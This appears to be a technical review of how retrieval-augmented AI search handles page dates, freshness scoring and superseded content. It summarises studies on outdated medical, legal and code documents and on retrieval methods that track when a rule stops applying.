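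Oh and colleagues gave one version of each page a collection date of July 16 and the other July 17, then swapped the dates. Across 595 pages, five open-weight models lost between 38 and 51 percentage points of accuracy when the older version had the date that matched the question. Telling the models not to select by collection date hardly helped. On a smaller set of 128 pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to establish a real effect. The open models followed a matching date, which isn't the same as preferring new text, so the comparison with Fang and colleagues is indirect. Still, the results suggest that a bias found in 2024 models may be small in the best current ones. Rerankers may be more prone to this bias, because they process many passages for every query, which gives developers a reason to use small, cheap models.

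### Where a page's date comes from

Even a model that handles dates perfectly needs correct ones, and a page can have several that disagree.

| Source | What it should record | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Visible date | When the publisher posted or updated the page | Missing, or easy to confuse with the date of an event or another article |
| Structured markup (machine-readable fields in the page's code) | First publication and last change | Missing, inconsistent with the visible date, or reset by the site's software |
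| Sitemap (a file that lists a site's pages for search engines) | Last change to each page | Software may give every page the day on which it rebuilt the file |
| Server header (information sent along with the page) | Last change to the file | A page assembled on request may show the current time |
| Search provider's field | Last update, as the provider estimates it | Depends on the sources above and on when the provider last fetched the page |

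Google advises publishers to show a clearly labelled byline date and repeat it in the markup, which has separate fields for publication and modification dates. It also tells them not to use the date of an event that the page describes, and to consider removing other dates if search picks the wrong one. Google's systems combine several factors to estimate a page's date because any of them can fail.

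Programs choose a single date by different rules. *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) describes a crawler that looks for dates in a page's address and code and takes the earliest. In *Navigating the Shift*, a comparison of AI answers with Google results, Chen, Wang and colleagues prefer the publication date to the modification date. SourceBench's judge looks for the last update first. Depending on the rule, a page published in 2012 and updated in 2025 can count as less than a year old or about thirteen years old.

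A date from the search provider can also mislead because the provider may hold an old copy of the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested this by changing pages and then asking AI search tools about them again. OpenAI's tool began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, but Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. In a second test, on 90 frequently changing public homepages, 65% of Anthropic's answers relied on copies stored over an hour earlier, and 7% on copies stored over a week earlier. A recently fetched page can still have old content. Some data providers, including Diffbot, supply the time they crawled a page, so a fifteen-year-old article crawled this morning would have today's date.

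### How accurately programs read dates

The best available figures come from *htmldate's Evaluation*, a page in the documentation of an open-source date extractor. It compares six programs on 1,000 web pages, most of them German, and counts a date as correct only if the day is right. In June 2026, accuracy ranged from 54% to 90%, and htmldate scored highest. When goose3 gave a date, it was right 93% of the time, but it often gave none, so its overall accuracy was just under 55%.

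These results probably overstate how well the program would do on ordinary search results. The developers tested their own program, and they used only pages whose date people could clearly determine. Chen and colleagues did not select pages this way when they collected the pages behind AI answers and Google results. They found a usable date for between 43% and 93% of the pages, depending on the system and topic. A freshness score therefore needs a rule for undated pages, and for some topics that rule will apply to more than half of all pages.

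### Updates that change almost nothing

A correct "last updated" date can still mislead. Fang and colleagues cite studies of web pages from 2004 and 2009 as evidence that most updates are minor. Correcting a typo or adjusting the formatting may be enough to reset the date, which would give the page the same freshness score as one that an expert rewrote that day.

Some publishers may reset dates on purpose. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Faking Article Dates Is An Old Trick* reports a complaint that *Fast Company* had given old articles the current date, both on the page and in the markup. Google's John Mueller replied that this was "an old trick". The trade site takes this to mean Google already handles it, since Google knows when it first found a page and when the text changed. That seems plausible for a search engine with years of stored copies, but a language model that receives one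 passage and one date has no earlier copy to compare.

A system with stored copies of pages could count an update only if enough of the main text had changed. This would exclude an update that only added a comma, but it would also penalise an editor who checked a page carefully and found nothing to correct.

### Turning age into a number

Search systems often calculate freshness from a half-life, the time it takes for the score to fall by half:

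freshness = 2^(−age / half-life)

A page published today scores 1. With a half-life of one year, it scores 0.5 after a year and 0.25 after two. The system then mixes this score with relevance, for example:

page score = 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × freshness

Suppose page A has a relevance of 0.80 and is three years old, while page B has a relevance of 0.70 and is one month old.

| Half-life | Page A | Page B |
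|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.60 | 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.944 = 0.77 |
| Ten years | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.812 = 0.80 | 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.994 = 0.79 |

Page B wins easily with the one-year half-life and narrowly loses with the ten-year one. The order changes at a half-life of about seven and a half years. Even with a freshness weight of only 0.3, a perfectly relevant three-year-old page would score 0.74 with a one-year half-life and lose to page B.

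If page A's publisher only fixes a typo and the page gets today's date, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.86 with the one-year half-life. Without a date, page A would score 0.56 if the system treated undated pages as very old, and 0.86 if it treated them as new. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested a reranker that combined relevance with recency, on sets of one current and two outdated documents. The reranker's benefit became small when dates were missing, and incorrect dates could favour the outdated documents.

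No single half-life suits every question. Copying the half-life from the pages that AI systems already cite can mislead, because it describes how quickly citations decline with age, and a page can remain correct long after AI systems stop citing it. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Beijing technology company, estimated such half-lives at 39 days for highly time-sensitive questions and 68 days for less sensitive ones. With a half-life of 68 days, page A's freshness would be about 0.00001.

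Other formulas lower a page's score even faster as it ages. Chen and colleagues compare systems by averaging 1 / (1 + age in days) and multiplying the result by the share of pages that have a date. A page gets 0.5 after one day and 0.03 after a month, so a few pages published this week can outweigh everything else.

### How old cited pages are

Chen and colleagues gave three AI systems and Google 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars, all asking for product rankings. They measured the age of the pages the AI systems cited and of Google's top results.

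| System | Median age, electronics | Median age, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 148 days |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 162 days |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 217 days |
| Google Search | 130 days | 493 days |

The AI systems used newer pages than Google did on both topics. The medians cover only the pages with a usable date, which for Google meant 62% of the electronics pages and 44% of the car pages. The excluded pages could change the comparison in either direction. Questions about the best products also favour recent pages, so these ages probably don't apply to history or mathematics.

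The figures also don't show that the models chose pages for their dates, because their search tools may have returned newer pages. Differences between websites could also matter, since a news site that AI systems cite often will also publish often. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, controlled for this by comparing pages within the same website, using 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about US home internet. Pages that were older by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread in age, received about 5% fewer citations, but the effect failed one of the study's five reliability tests. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, a study by a marketing firm, made a similar comparison for business software and found that older pages received slightly more citations.

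## Freshness as validity: 317 rules and recommendations that changed

Doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well. When the guidance narrowed, pages with the old advice became outdated regardless of their age. A freshness score based on dates can't detect this. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger of the University of Southern Denmark collected 317 such changes and tested whether an outdated document could make a language model abandon a correct answer.

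The set has 87 reversals in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each consists of a question, the current answer, a formerly correct answer, and a document supporting each answer. The content comes from dated official sources, but each document is a single line giving a year and a recommended approach. In the main test, the line begins "Most current retrieved documentation" even when the recommendation is obsolete, and the prompt instructs the model to follow the documentation if it conflicts with the model's prior knowledge.

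### Counting only the answers that a document spoils

Each model first answers every question without a document. The questions it gets right form the base of the measure, and the model then answers them again with the outdated document:

poisoning rate = correct answers that the document turns wrong / all answers that were correct without it

For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly unaided, then got 39 of those wrong when given the document, so its rate is 39 / 51, or 76%. The rate excludes the 36 questions it missed unaided, because the document didn't cause those errors. This makes models harder to compare, because their rates are based on partly different questions.

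GPT-4o labelled each answer as current, superseded or unclear, and unclear answers counted as wrong. Its labels matched the final human labels on 92.5% of 200 sampled answers, but on only 84% of those about platform policy.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
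| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |

Software had the lowest rate for three of the four models. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in medicine but better in software, so size alone gave no protection. Knowing the answer didn't protect a model either. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field, yet it lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. It lost far fewer in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though the last two samples are tiny.

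Ahmed and colleagues also gave six open models the current medical documents with the same instruction. No correct answer became wrong, and the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had missed. Qwen2.5-7B went from 51 correct answers to 86. With the outdated documents, it kept only 12 of its original 51 correct answers. The prompt told the models to follow the documents, and they followed both kinds, so these figures partly measure how well the models follow instructions.

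### What the models do without an instruction

Ahmed and colleagues varied the heading and the instruction independently to separate the document's effect from the prompt's. They tested Qwen on 51 medical questions and Llama on 53, using only questions that each model had answered correctly unaided.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading with the year, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
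| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, instruction to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, instruction to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

The neutral version is probably closer to ordinary web search, where a page comes with a date but the model isn't told to believe it. Even then, about a third of the correct medical answers disappeared. Neutral rates in the other three fields were 29% to 44% for Qwen and 15% to 17% for Llama. Developers often try to reduce invented answers by telling a model to rely on its sources rather than its memory, but this moves the model towards the results in the lower half of the table.

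The "most current" heading matters for freshness scores because resetting an update date is misleading in much the same way. Without an instruction, the heading raised Qwen's rate by 24 percentage points and Llama's by only four, an increase that could be due to chance.

A warning may not be enough to prevent the error. In a separate prompt, the same two models received each medical recommendation with its source date and the date of the question, and classified it as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations uncertain and 86 of the current ones current, so it partly distinguished the two groups. But when told to follow the document, it still gave wrong or unclear answers for 36 of 49 outdated recommendations it had labelled uncertain. Llama labelled every outdated recommendation superseded, along with 39 current ones, and still failed on 35 of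 53 questions afterwards.

These rates don't transfer directly to live search. A real page would contain reasons, exceptions and perhaps a notice that newer guidance exists, any of which could make a model more or less likely to rely on it. The poisoning results, apart from those for GPT-5.5, come mostly from open models released in 2024. A search-augmented model also usually receives more than one document.

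### The same document on two dates

The comparison of current and outdated documents has another weakness. The two recommend different things, and a model might find one recommendation more plausible for reasons unrelated to time. Ahmed and colleagues therefore took 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old rule ended. They kept the old document, the question and the answer options identical and changed only the date on which someone supposedly asks, so that the document is still valid on the earlier date but not on the later one.

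They measured how much more often a model chose the old answer while it was valid than afterwards. If a model chose the old answer for 45 of the 50 questions on the earlier date and for 39 on the later date, the gap would be 90% minus 78%, or 12 percentage points. A perfect model would have a gap of 100 points.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
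|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one on only six and seven of the 50 questions. Once the prompt stated when the rule had ended, Qwen2.5-72B switched on all 50, whether this was given in a sentence or a table. Llama-3.1-70B switched on 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

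Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer validity from ordinary dates. That is a little harsh, because dates alone don't show whether a recommendation still holds. A model given a recommendation from 2015 and a current date of 2025 has to recall whether anything changed in between, and models do this poorly. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested recall with 721 questions built from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate on what older versions recommended as on the current version. Adding search tools changed the results by between −3% and +14%.

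A stated end date reduces the task to comparing two dates, which is easy for a large model. Ahmed and colleagues found support for this in the models' internal activity. When they copied the activity at the position of the question's date from one prompt into another that differed only in that date, the model's preference between the two answers shifted accordingly. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. So the large models seem able to use a period of validity without any special mechanism for time, as long as someone supplies the period.

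The newest version of a page can also be the wrong one. Courts generally decide a case under the law in force at the time. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) asked 13 models questions from Thai court decisions and gave them either the text of that law or the current text. Using the current text lowered the answers' scores by 0.45 points out of 10 where an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them where it had changed only the wording. An update date would not distinguish between these two kinds of amendment.

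### When old and new pages compete

Real searches often return current and outdated pages together, and recent models handle this better than the one-document test might suggest. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations, supplying the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. According to an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct recommendation in 91.6%, but applied the revision in full in only 77.9%. In a small model that the researchers examined closely, the usual errors were omissions, such as leaving out a condition on which patients should have the treatment, and only 5.9% of answers kept outdated content. However, the prompts identified the earlier recommendation,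 which ordinary search results may not do.

A system could also try to remove outdated pages before the model reads them. The recency-aware reranker that Ahmed and colleagues tested scored the four closest matches in its document collection like this:

page score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions a replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The table gives the share of harmed answers before and after reranking.

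| Field and model | With correct dates | Without dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

Correct dates reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, none of the changes was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the current document in any field, so it did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

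Even with correct dates, more than half of the answers were still harmed. These percentages appear to cover all 187 law and medical questions, including those the model would have missed anyway, so they aren't comparable with the earlier rates. The recency scale may be part of the problem. In a collection spanning 40 years, a document four years newer gains only 0.5 × 4 / 40 = 0.05, and a slightly closer match in wording cancels that. In an easier preliminary test, a simple rule that favoured newer documents eliminated the harm for GPT-4o and Claude, but it depended on every current document having a correct date.

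In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the same conflict on a much larger scale. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences whose facts had changed, and had a language model write 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. One question is who holds the British royal office of Master of the Horse, which passed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde. They then built a search engine over 219,463 documents that included old and new versions of the same articles.

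| Search method | Current document in the top five | Outdated document in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 87% | 88% |
| Relevance with a discount for age | 70% | 50% |

The discount removed many outdated documents, but it also removed current ones, probably because newer articles on other subjects outranked correct articles that nobody had edited recently. When Ouyang and colleagues then split the documents into passages and selected five by similarity of meaning, the five included at least one outdated passage for 53% or 55% of questions, depending on the model that measured similarity. Adding a reranker raised those figures slightly, because it was better at finding passages on the right subject but couldn't separate outdated passages from current ones.

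Next they tested how much an outdated passage affects a model's answers when the current one is also present. Every model received three passages, and the irrelevant ones resembled the question but didn't answer it. A model's score was its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with "unsure" counting as zero.

| Passages supplied | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
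|---|---|---|---|---|
| One current, two irrelevant | 88.7 | 88.4 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| One current, one outdated, one irrelevant | 67.0 | 63.3 | 48.2 | 34.6 |

Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one lowered scores by at least 20 points, even though the models had today's date, the last-modified date of every document and an instruction to use the most recent information. When the models received only the current and outdated passages, putting the newer one first raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 73 to 84 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 34 to 8. Putting the older one first raised Qwen's score to 62, which suggests that Qwen tended to answer from whichever passage came last.

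An outdated passage without a current one was worse than no passage. Llama-3.1-70B answered wrongly 83% of the time when it had one outdated and one irrelevant passage. Without any passages, it was wrong 29% of the time, because it usually expressed uncertainty.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their outdated documents are earlier versions of the same articles and therefore nearly identical to the current ones. A live search engine normally has one version of each Wikipedia article, while outdated material on the wider web comes from many sites. The retrieval figures are thus poor estimates of how often real searches return outdated pages, but they are better evidence that similarity of meaning can't distinguish a current statement from the one it replaced.

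Rerankers designed to weigh dates face the same trade-off as the age discount. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about the latest state of something, with a timestamp on every passage. When a reranker placed a wrong passage above the right one, the wrong passage was outdated in 84% to 98% of cases. Fang and colleagues found a preference for newer dates when the text of the passages stayed the same, whereas the old passages in *FRESCO* often contained more detail on the subject, which outweighed the date. The percentages also depend on how many of the 50 wrong passages per question were outdated.

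TempRALM, one method in the comparison, adds a separate score for time. Compared with an ordinary reranker, it raised ranking quality from 62 to 78 out of 100 on questions about changing facts, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on questions whose answers don't change. An and colleagues had given the passages for those stable questions random timestamps, so using dates could only make the ranking worse. Rewriting the reranker's instructions also raised the score on changing facts to 78, with no loss on stable ones.

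### Recording when a page stops applying

If models can use the date a fact stopped being valid but can't infer it from the publication date, a retrieval system needs to store the two dates separately. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store that records when each fact became valid, when it stopped being valid, and what replaced it. Ordinary searches return only the facts that are valid now, but the others stay in the store and could still be used to answer questions about the past.

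Choosing a page version by the date a question asks about can make answers more accurate. Oh and colleagues had a program select the latest version of a Wikipedia page that existed on that date, instead of giving the model both an older and a newer version. Accuracy on questions about the earlier date rose by 15 to 31 percentage points across five open models. The rule works only if the system can identify the two texts as versions of one page. It can also discard a later correction of a statement that was already wrong on the earlier date.

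Supersession is harder to detect when the replacement is a separate document, because it may share few words with the question. Someone who asks whether a drug is approved will get the approval notice, while the recall notice uses different terms and ranks much lower. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) proposes a test that search results fail if they include a superseded document without its replacement or lead to the wrong answer. On US Food and Drug Administration records, ordinary similarity search passed for 6.4% of questions. A two-stage search, which finds the matching document and then looks for later documents about the same drug that could override it, passed for 77.4%. The two-stage search relies on rules about which types of document override others, and these are much easier to write for a regulator's records than for the open web.

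Most web pages don't state a period of validity either. The retrieval system in *post-graph-rag* (2026) fills in start and end dates only when the text gives them, discards vague expressions such as "later", and treats a fact without dates as valid at all times. Because texts rarely give dates, the system relies mainly on lists of contradictory statements, such as that a regulator approves a drug and that it bans it. When two statements conflict, the one from the later document replaces the earlier one. Document order again decides the outcome, but only between contradictory statements, so a correct old page on another subject isn't affected.

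## Superseded law and deprecated code in retrieved pages

Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and it has been 25% since 2022, but the article's number has not changed. An accountant correcting a company's 2018 return needs the superseded text, because the official page, though current and well maintained, gives the wrong rate for that year.

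Programmers have the same problem when a library (a collection of ready-made functions) renames a function or changes how to call it. In law and software, unlike most of the web, somebody usually records what changed and when, so both are good places to test whether such records would help a search-augmented model more than an update date does.

### French tax law with every version on file

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested what happens when a model gets the wrong version of the right article of law. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from.) They collected 32,436 versions of about 8,000 tax provisions from the French government's legal database, Légifrance, which records when each version starts and stops applying. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions. Some versions of other articles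 won't take effect until as late as 2031, so the newest text can be the wrong one even for a question about today.

Each of the 209 test questions is about a figure that applied on a particular date. A program checks the answers by matching text and numbers, and marks an answer correct if it contains both the right article number and the right figure. Cymbler and colleagues avoided an LLM judge because it might remember today's figure and wrongly accept it. The article number adds little difficulty because 175 of the questions already contain it.

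| What the model received | Correct answers, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| No text | 3.0% |
| The right article, current version | 2.7% |
| The right article, version in force on the date in question | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version in force on that date | 98.3% |

The first two results are low partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question a model could answer unaided in any of four attempts. They also dropped questions whose historical figure still appears in the current text, except one they kept as a check. Article 219 is missing from the scored questions because the leading models tend to know its old rates. So the 2.7% applies only to figures that have changed, for which the current version of the correct article is almost no help. It isn't an estimate of how often a legal assistant gets tax questions right.

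The jump to 99.1% is better evidence, because the questions, models and prompt stayed the same and only the version of the article changed. Today's version may have hurt GPT-5.5, which gave 25 correct answers with no text and 17 with that version. But Claude Opus 4.7 went from 16 to 22, so these differences may be chance.

The last row is the most relevant to a real search system, because there the system had to find the article itself. It first finds five articles using a mix of keyword search and similarity of meaning, then looks up the version of each that was in force on the relevant date. This means it doesn't have to use similarity of meaning to distinguish two versions that differ by one number, which the search methods Ouyang and colleagues tried on Wikipedia failed to do. The right version was missing from the five for only two questions, both about the same article.

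These conditions were favourable because the date was in the question and the researchers had checked that each article's extract, limited to 8,000 characters, included the figure the model needed. An earlier limit of 6,000 characters had cut the figure from a few long articles. Cymbler and Guez work for Talia, a Paris company that keeps the search system private, so outsiders can rescore the published answers but can't rerun the search.

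### German statutes against open web search

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) includes a comparison with models that search the open web, which Cymbler and colleagues left out. A language model wrote 697 questions from successive versions of six German statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer kept 312 of them.

Some questions need a rule that is newer than the model's training. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law has accepted email since January 1, 2025, whereas it used to require a signed letter. Other questions need an old rule. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on March 3, 2017, without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after an amendment took effect on August 24 of that year. The question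 doesn't mention the amendment, so the date is the only clue that the old law applies.

The researchers' own system reads the date from the question and discards every provision that was not in force on that date. The model names a statute, and the system searches that statute's remaining provisions. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of answers with a fully correct conclusion, and the second is the percentage that applied exactly the right version of the law.

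| Questions and model | No sources | Open web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 |
| New rule, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 |
| Old rule, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 |
| Old rule, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 |
| Old rule, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 |
| Several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 |
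| Several provisions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 |
| Several provisions, DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 |

Models reached more correct conclusions with the filtered statutes than with web search in every row. These scores overstate how well all the systems did, however, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. ChatGPT-5.1 with web search reached the right conclusion in 47% of answers, but its legal reasoning was fully correct in only 3.5%. The version figures are more informative. Web search beat the filtered statutes on these once, when Claude Opus 4.5 had to combine several provisions. A second form of the filtered system, in which the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents, reached 67% in that case.

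The ChatGPT and Claude models decided what to look up and used their companies' own search tools, so this part of the test is fairly close to how a deployed assistant works. With web search, they had particular trouble with older law, scoring 0.20 to 0.24 lower on older cases than on cases from after October 2014, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without web search, the difference was small. Prior and colleagues suspect that web search favours fresh pages and so returns the current statute too often.

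Old statutes may also be hard to find online. According to Prior and colleagues, Germany has no official, public, machine-readable database of past versions, so they took theirs from a private website, buzer.de. Their system searched the same collection that the questions came from, while the web tools had to search the whole internet. Some of the gap must come from this advantage.

A fairer test of the filter is to search the same statutes without it, which Prior and colleagues did for some of the questions. They report a "substantial drop in accuracy" but give no figures. So the filter helps, but it is unknown how much of the lead over web search is due to it.

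They also used an LLM judge, an approach Cymbler and colleagues had rejected. The risk is smaller here because the judge had a reference answer that applied the right version of the law. On 192 answers that a legal expert also scored, the judge's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.123 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about half a step on SourceBench's five-point scale.

### Does code search prefer current code?

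When the maintainers of a software library deprecate a function, they tell programmers to stop using it, usually because they have added a better one. The old function often keeps working for a while before a later release removes it. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, programmers once converted numbers to decimal format with the first of these lines and should now use the second:

- `tf.to_float(x)`
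- `tf.cast(x, tf.float32)`

A tutorial that uses the first line may be clear and otherwise correct, and it will match a search about converting numbers as well as a newer tutorial would.

Geng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoQuIR*, tested whether code search distinguishes deprecated code from updated code. They used more than 26,000 Python functions, each in a deprecated and an updated form, and had GPT-4o-mini describe what each one does without naming the functions involved. They then used 23 retrievers, the models or formulas that run a first search, to score both forms against the description. A retriever whose scores are unaffected by deprecation should rank the updated form first about half the time.

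The best retriever, Voyage-code-3, chose correctly for 57.3% of the pairs, and 21 of the 23 retrievers fell between 46.7% and 57.3%. This is close to what one should expect, because the description fits both forms equally well. A retriever could tell which was correct only if it had learned elsewhere that one of the functions is obsolete.

The other two retrievers scored below 20%, with the keyword formula BM25 lowest at 17.7%. BM25 is unlikely to have a bias towards obsolete functions. Geng and colleagues count a tie as a failure, and a keyword formula may often give two nearly identical pieces of code the same score. BM25 also favours shorter texts, and in the TensorFlow example the deprecated line is shorter. The table probably contains a copying error too, because two pairs of unrelated retrievers have identical figures on six of the seven datasets. This doesn't affect the highest or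 lowest result, but the figures for at least two retrievers in the middle are doubtful.

Some of the retrievers accept written instructions, so Geng and colleagues instructed them to prefer high-quality code and then to prefer low-quality code. The rankings hardly changed. Training two retrievers on pairs of good and bad code worked much better. They then ranked the better code first far more often, with little loss of relevance. For deprecation, however, the training pairs came from the same list of replaced functions as the test, so the retrievers may have memorised that list, which has only 145 entries. A system could instead look functions up in a stored list, which would be easier to update when the next release comes out.

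### Code for one particular version

Preferring current code is also wrong for some users. Companies often stay on an old release because upgrading would break other parts of their software, and they can't use functions added later. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 problems that each specify a library version, and runs their code to see whether it works. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so they were probably in most of the models' training data, and the models had to match each function to the right version.

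One problem requires a violin plot with the smoothing set to 1.5, using version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o-mini wrote `bw=1.5`, but version 0.13.0 had replaced `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

Web search didn't solve this kind of problem. GPT-4o passed 49.1% of the tests without search, but 23.9% to 33.5% as an agent with search, depending on which of three search tools it used. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 45.1% without search and 44.1% to 46.5% with it. The agents also worked in several steps instead of answering at once, so search may not have caused GPT-4o's lower scores, but there is no sign that it gave the models the information they lacked.

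Supplying the relevant documentation helped more. GPT-4.1's score rose from 48.5% to 58.5% when it received the three closest documents from a collection that Misra and colleagues had assembled for these problems. On average, those three included only about half of the documents needed for a problem, so a better search might have raised the score further.

Letting the agents run their code also helped in most cases. GPT-4o with Google's search tool went from 25.4% to 50.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score of any agent, 55.3%. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would do better, but mistakes in code are still easier to notice than mistakes in law, because a program that fails gives an error message, while an answer with the wrong tax rate looks the same as a correct one. Running the code can still miss a deprecated function, since the function may still work. The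 seaborn answer failed because the test specifically rejected the old setting.

### When the model already has the right page

The documentation also has to be detailed enough to work from. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 changes to Python libraries. All the changes came from releases after December 2023, which they assumed were too recent to be in the models' training. Some prompts had only a short note, for example that SciPy had removed its histogram function and programmers should use NumPy's instead. Others also included the full documentation.

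With the note alone, 75% of the programs made some use of the changed function, and 43% of those ran. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly 32% of all programs that both used the function and ran. With full documentation, 66% of the programs that used the function ran. A release note and a reference page can have the same date and describe the same change, so a freshness score would rate them equally, but the reference page was much more useful to these models.

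Ashik and colleagues interpret the failures as a conflict between the new information and what the models learned in training. Such a conflict explains only some of the failures. Of the 270 changes, 97 are new functions with no earlier version to learn, and only 45 are deprecations. When a model failed to adopt a change, it had used the old function in 16% of cases and left out the required one in 42%. Among programs that adopted the change but didn't run, incorrect parameters caused 27% of the failures. Prompts that made the models reason first or check their own code raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 percentage points. The models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were old or small by 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

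### Return the document that no later one cancels

All of these tests either supply the current rule or leave the search to find it by relevance. Bacellar argues that relevance is the wrong target when one document can cancel another. Suppose someone asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The closest match is the original warning, which says that no fix exists. Two months later, the developers published a release note for the version that fixed the flaw. The note shares few words with the question, and in a collection of about 2,300 documents it ranked 420th by similarity of meaning, too low for an ordinary search to pass it to a model.

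Bacellar's rule has three steps:

1. Find the documents that match the question. Call this set A.
2. Add every document that cancels one of them, directly or through a chain. This larger set is the closure, cl(A).
3. Remove every document that another one cancels. What remains is the front, so the target is front(cl(A)).

Suppose a 2019 notice replaced a 2015 rule, and a 2023 notice replaced the 2019 one. A search that initially finds only the 2015 rule should still return the 2023 notice. Returning the 2015 rule with it would also pass Bacellar's test, but returning only the 2015 and 2019 documents would fail. Ordinary ranking can't enforce this requirement because it scores each document against the question and ignores how the documents relate to each other.

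The table shows how often the cancelling document reached the top five results. The last column is for Bacellar's two-stage search, which follows a stored link from the original document.

| Test | Keyword search | Similarity of meaning | Search, then link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 security advisories | 13.8% | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| 122 overruled US Supreme Court cases | 89.3% | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| 500 drug records | 0.4% | 6.4% | 77.4% |

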